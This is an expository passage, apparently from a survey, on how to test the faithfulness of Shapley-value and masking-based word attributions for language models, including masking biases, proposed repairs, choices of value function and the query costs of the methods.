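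Unlike these masking tests, the $R^2$ that Butler and colleagues report uses the scores themselves and not just their ranking. If $\hat v$ is the formula built from the explanation and $\bar v$ the average output, then

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_S\bigl(\hat v(S)-v(S)\bigr)^2}{\sum_S\bigl(v(S)-\bar v\bigr)^2}.$$

In practice, the sums run over a random sample of new masks. This is close to one kind of test that Lyu and colleagues recommend, in which the explanation has to predict the model's behaviour on cases it wasn't built from. This measure is also harder to satisfy by chance than a test of rankings. But the new cases are still masked texts, so it shares the main weakness of masking tests.

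### What masked text does to a test

A model may not have been trained on any text full of padding, so when its confidence falls after a word is removed, the cause may be the missing word or the unusual text that remains. Lyu and colleagues consider this problem worse for language than for images, because removing a word can make a sentence ungrammatical, while removing a pixel hardly changes a picture.

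Sara Hooker and colleagues measured the problem for images with a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). They removed the top-scored pixels from both the training and test images, then retrained the classifier. It still reached decent accuracy with 90% of the pixels gone. Much of the drop in accuracy in tests without retraining may therefore come from the altered images being unlike the training data, rather than from lost information. But ROAR tests the retrained model, which may have learned to use the remaining pixels, rather than the model that needed explaining.

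The choice of replacement can also favour particular methods. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) notes that replacing words with padding rewards methods that select tokens whose internal representations differ most from that of the padding token. This bias can be hard to see when the explanation and the test use the same replacement. Chen and colleagues used padding both to compute and to test the scores in their text experiments, so if the model's output changed only because padding was an odd substitute for a word, that word would look important in both.

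When a masking test compares explanation methods on one model and one set of texts, padding doesn't affect their order if it lowers the model's confidence by the same amount whichever word it replaces. If the effect differs between words, the order may change. *Robust Infidelity* reports that step-by-step masking takes texts outside the training distribution and that different models react to this in different ways. A larger fall in confidence for one model than for another therefore doesn't show that the first model's explanations are more faithful.

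One simple check is to repeat the test with a different way of removing words. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* reports similar results from deleting words and from replacing them with padding, so it is less likely that padding alone determined its results.

Lyu and colleagues object more fundamentally that a masking test treats one explanation method, masking, as the truth, which is why no method can beat leave-one-out when only one word is masked. Researchers have also shown that a search algorithm can optimise comprehensiveness and sufficiency directly, so a method can outscore others by targeting the test itself. The measures still have some value, since explanations found this way also did fairly well on several other measures.

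### Proposed repairs

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful if its scores predict the effects of a family of changes, specified by the analyst, to within a stated tolerance, and if the model's training covered texts changed in that way. When "good" is deleted from the toy text, the Shapley value misses the true effect by 1.5, so it isn't faithful for that deletion at any tolerance below 1.5.

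A developer can meet the training condition by including masked texts in fine-tuning, so that masking is no longer unusual. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) tried this on 16 data sets and used statistical tests to check that masked texts were not unusual inputs for the model. Of the nine kinds of importance score compared, those that use masking became consistently more faithful. This is the most convincing of the repairs because it removes the cause of the problem. However, the analyst must be able to fine-tune the model, and the result is again a different model from the original.

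Soft masking, as *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes it, needs no retraining and hides a random part of the numbers that represent each word, instead of the whole word. If a word has a score $s$ between 0 and 1, the sufficiency test keeps each of its numbers with probability $s$, and the comprehensiveness test keeps each with probability $1-s$. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) identifies a bias in this procedure. Suppose one method gives three words the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another gives them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both methods rank the words identically, but the sufficiency test keeps 80% of the information for the first and only 20% for the second. The paper proposes transforming the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share. Even with this correction, a word with a fifth of its numbers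 set to zero doesn't correspond to any real word.

Another solution is to build a task with a known answer. Researchers can label a collection of reviews at random, then change every article to "the" in texts labelled positive and to "a" in the rest. A model that beats chance on new texts must be using the articles, so a faithful explanation should give them the highest scores. Lyu and colleagues recommend such tests but regard them as a minimum, because a method that finds a planted word may still fail on ordinary text. This example also tests only scores for single words, but one could test interaction scores by making the label depend on two planted words together.

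### Phrases and generated answers

A phrase's score has to be converted into word scores for a test that masks one word at a time, and the conversion can lose the information the phrase score added. Suppose "waste of time" lowers the log-odds by 3, but only if all three words are visible, and "dull" lowers them by 2 by itself. Treated as one player, the phrase scores −3 and ranks above "dull". That order is right even when only one word is masked, because masking any word of the phrase removes its whole effect. But if the analyst divides the −3 equally among the three words, each gets −1 and "dull" wrongly ranks first.

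Masking the whole phrase avoids this, but it removes three words instead of one, which gives methods that score long phrases an advantage unless the test also limits the number of words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adapts comprehensiveness and sufficiency to single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer spans. The test adds one explanation at a time, up to a maximum calculated separately for each kind of explanation and each text. Results for phrases and words are comparable only to the extent that these maximums give both a fair share of the text.

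Fidelity is also hard to test on generated answers, because a model can fill gaps with what it learned in training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) compares a sentence of the original output with what the model writes from only the selected source sentences, and then with what it writes without them. Removing the selected sentences had a limited effect whichever attribution method was used, since the model could still produce plausible text. A small effect may therefore mean that the selected sentences were the wrong ones or that the model didn't need the source.

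The results also depended on how the researchers compared the two texts. Methods that choose sentences by matching words did better when the comparison measured general similarity than when it tested whether one text followed from the other. The researchers attribute this difference to shared wording.

### One model, several sets of Shapley values

The choice of replacement affects the explanation as well as the test. Sundararajan and Najmi compare several ways to define the value function. With $x$ for the text and $f$ for the model, three of them are

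$$\begin{aligned}
\text{fixed replacement:}\quad & v(S)=f(x_S;\,x'_{N\setminus S}),\\
\text{random replacement:}\quad & v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[f(x_S;\,x'_{N\setminus S})\bigr],\\
\text{conditional replacement:}\quad & v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].
\end{aligned}$$

The conditional version averages only over texts that agree with the visible words. Suppose a collection consists of two equally common texts, "not really good" and "not very bad", for which the toy model returns −1 and 0. The exact Shapley values for "not really good" are then:

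| Replacement | "not" | "really" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | −1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Words drawn from a random text | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Texts that agree with the visible words | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |

"Good" has a positive score with padding and a negative score otherwise. With replacements from the collection, "not" scores 0 because every text contains it. In the last row, "really" has a negative score although the model doesn't use it, because its presence implies that "good" is also in the text. These scores contain no approximation error.

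Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model that predicted the progress of diabetes. The model used only three of its ten inputs, but conditional replacement gave nonzero scores to the other seven. They also show that when every value in the data is unique, any visible input identifies the case completely, so all the inputs get equal scores, however the model uses them. This problem could arise for a long review with several rare words if the analyst looked for matching reviews in the collection.

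They conclude that the proof that only one rule satisfies the Shapley properties loses its force, because the value function still has to be chosen. They recommend replacing removed inputs with fixed values, and they prove a separate uniqueness result for this method. Inputs the model doesn't use then always score zero. But the analyst still has to choose the replacement, such as padding or a mask token.

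Conditional replacement is meant to avoid strange texts, but the substituted words can distort a word's score. In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, Xiaolei Lu gives the example of the review "plot is fun but confusing", which BERT classifies as negative. When a language model filled in the missing words, one result was "practice is fun but brief", with a 51% probability of being negative. Putting "plot" back in place of "practice" lowered this to 3%. Because "practice" had an effect of its own, "plot" seemed to count strongly against the negative classification, although Lu's reference ranking has it as the second most important word supporting that classification. The reference ranking isn't an independent standard, since it came from candidates proposed by researchers and compared in masking tests.

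Lu's remedy gives less weight to substitutes that are informative about the class on their own. As printed, the algorithm multiplies the model's output without the word by a weight between 0 and 1, but leaves the output with the word unchanged. If both outputs are 0.8 and the weight is 0.5, the word scores 0.4 even though it didn't change the output. The scores are no longer Shapley values and may not satisfy efficiency.

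Yet the remedy improved results in masking tests with BERT on five data sets, for both random and conditional replacement. Random replacement did better than conditional replacement on three of the data sets, two of reviews and one of sentence pairs. Training the language model on the task's own texts considerably improved the conditional versions, so their weaker results were partly due to poor substitutes.

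The same experiments show that masking tests have little to do with plausibility. A researcher ranked the words in 83 film reviews from SST-2 and 86 requests to a voice assistant. For random replacement, the remedy raised the average correlation with the researcher's rankings from 0.10 to 0.23 on the reviews, but left it at 0.13 on the requests. GPT-4's rankings correlated far more strongly with the researcher's, at 0.71 on the reviews and 0.86 on the requests. But neither the researcher's rankings nor GPT-4's did better than the explanation methods in masking tests.

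### What each method costs

The table compares the methods on a text of 20 words. They differ in more than the number of queries, because each reduction in queries depends on an assumption and leaves something out.

| Method | What gets a score | Coalitions tried | Queries for 20 words | Assumption | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | words | all | 1,048,576 | the replacement is suitable | how words combine |
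| Random orders | words | those met in sampled orders | 21 per order | enough orders | precision |
| KernelSHAP | words | a random sample | chosen by the analyst | enough samples | precision |
| L-Shapley, $k=1$, 2, 3 | words | nearby words only | 80; 320; 1,280 | distant words hardly interact | long-range effects |
| C-Shapley by regression | words | runs of up to four words | 74 | separate runs add up | effects across gaps |
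| Phrases as players, four phrases | phrases | all sets of phrases | 16 | the grouping fits the model | differences within phrases |
| Owen value, four phrases of five words | phrases and words | one phrase partly visible at a time | 976 | the grouping fits the model | equal treatment of words in different groups |
| PartitionSHAP, evenly split tree | blocks and words | blocks of the tree | 300 if completed | the tree fits the model | detail, if queries run out |
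| LS-Tree | words, with an interaction score per unit | units of the parse | up to 40 | the parse fits the model | efficiency |
| HEDGE | pieces at every level | neighbouring pieces | about 3,000 | pieces interact with neighbours | scores that add up |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | words and pairs | a random sample | about 210 or more | larger sets matter little | effects of three or more words |
| SPEX | sets of words | specially designed masks | 21,504 | few large effects | many small effects |
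| ProxySPEX | sets of words | random masks | 173 to 691 | large sets come with their subsets | isolated large sets |
| L-SHAP, one neighbour | words or phrases | nearly complete texts | 40 | distant units don't duplicate each other | distant redundancy |

The L-Shapley figures follow Chen and colleagues' formula, $2^{2k}d$. Some coalitions occur more than once near the ends of the text, so a program that stores every result needs only 76, 272 and 960 queries. The 74 queries for C-Shapley cover 20 single words, 19 pairs, 18 runs of three words and 17 runs of four.

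At one query a second, a realistic speed for a large language model, computing the exact Shapley values would take 12 days, while L-Shapley of order 1 would take 80 seconds. Quadrupling the number of queries halves the typical error of estimates from random word orders. In L-Shapley, it extends the neighborhood by one word on each side, which improves a word's score only if that word interacts with one of the added words.

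A language model that samples its words can give different answers to the same prompt. Naudot and colleagues show in *llmSHAP* that if a program queries the model again each time a coalition comes up, even the full Shapley formula no longer guarantees efficiency. Reusing the first answer for each coalition restores the guarantee, but every score then depends on one random answer per coalition. Averaging ten answers per coalition would cut the random error by about two-thirds, but L-Shapley of order 1 would then need 800 queries instead of 80.

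### Comparisons at equal cost

*SkillShapley* (2026) compares methods for estimating Shapley values, with the steps in written instructions for AI agents as the players. The researchers let each method test the same number of distinct versions of the instructions, and repeated the comparison at several limits. Reusing a result did not count toward the limit. For instructions with few steps, they could compute the exact Shapley values and measure each method's error. At small limits, their own estimator, BAES, had lower errors than random orders and two refinements of them. They attribute part of BAES's lead to choosing versions it could reuse.

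*MaxShapley* (2025) counts tokens instead of queries, which is closer to what users of a language model pay for. It divides credit for a generated answer among the sources that a search engine found. On MuSiQUE, a set of questions that require several sources, KernelSHAP needed at least 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley to identify the relevant sources equally well. On MS MARCO, a collection of search queries, it needed about four times as many for a similar result.

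This advantage comes partly from measuring something different. MaxShapley uses a language model to break the answer into key points and judge how well each source supports them. This avoids generating and judging new answers for many sets of sources, but the scores then describe support for the answer rather than how the model's output changes when a source is missing.

More queries can also make a single method much more accurate. Xiao and colleagues tested how well ConCite, a sampling method, finds stored values in a context of about 5,000 tokens. With 8 samples it was right 83% of the time for Llama-3 and 81% for Mistral, and with 64 samples it was always right. A simple text search would also score 100% on this task, so the result is more a measure of how many samples ConCite needs to locate an answer than of its faithfulness to the model.

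None of these comparisons includes L-Shapley or C-Shapley. *SkillShapley* includes a method that uses only small coalitions, but that method limits the number of visible steps, not the distance between them. Its results therefore can't show whether nearby words are a better use of a small budget than randomly chosen ones.
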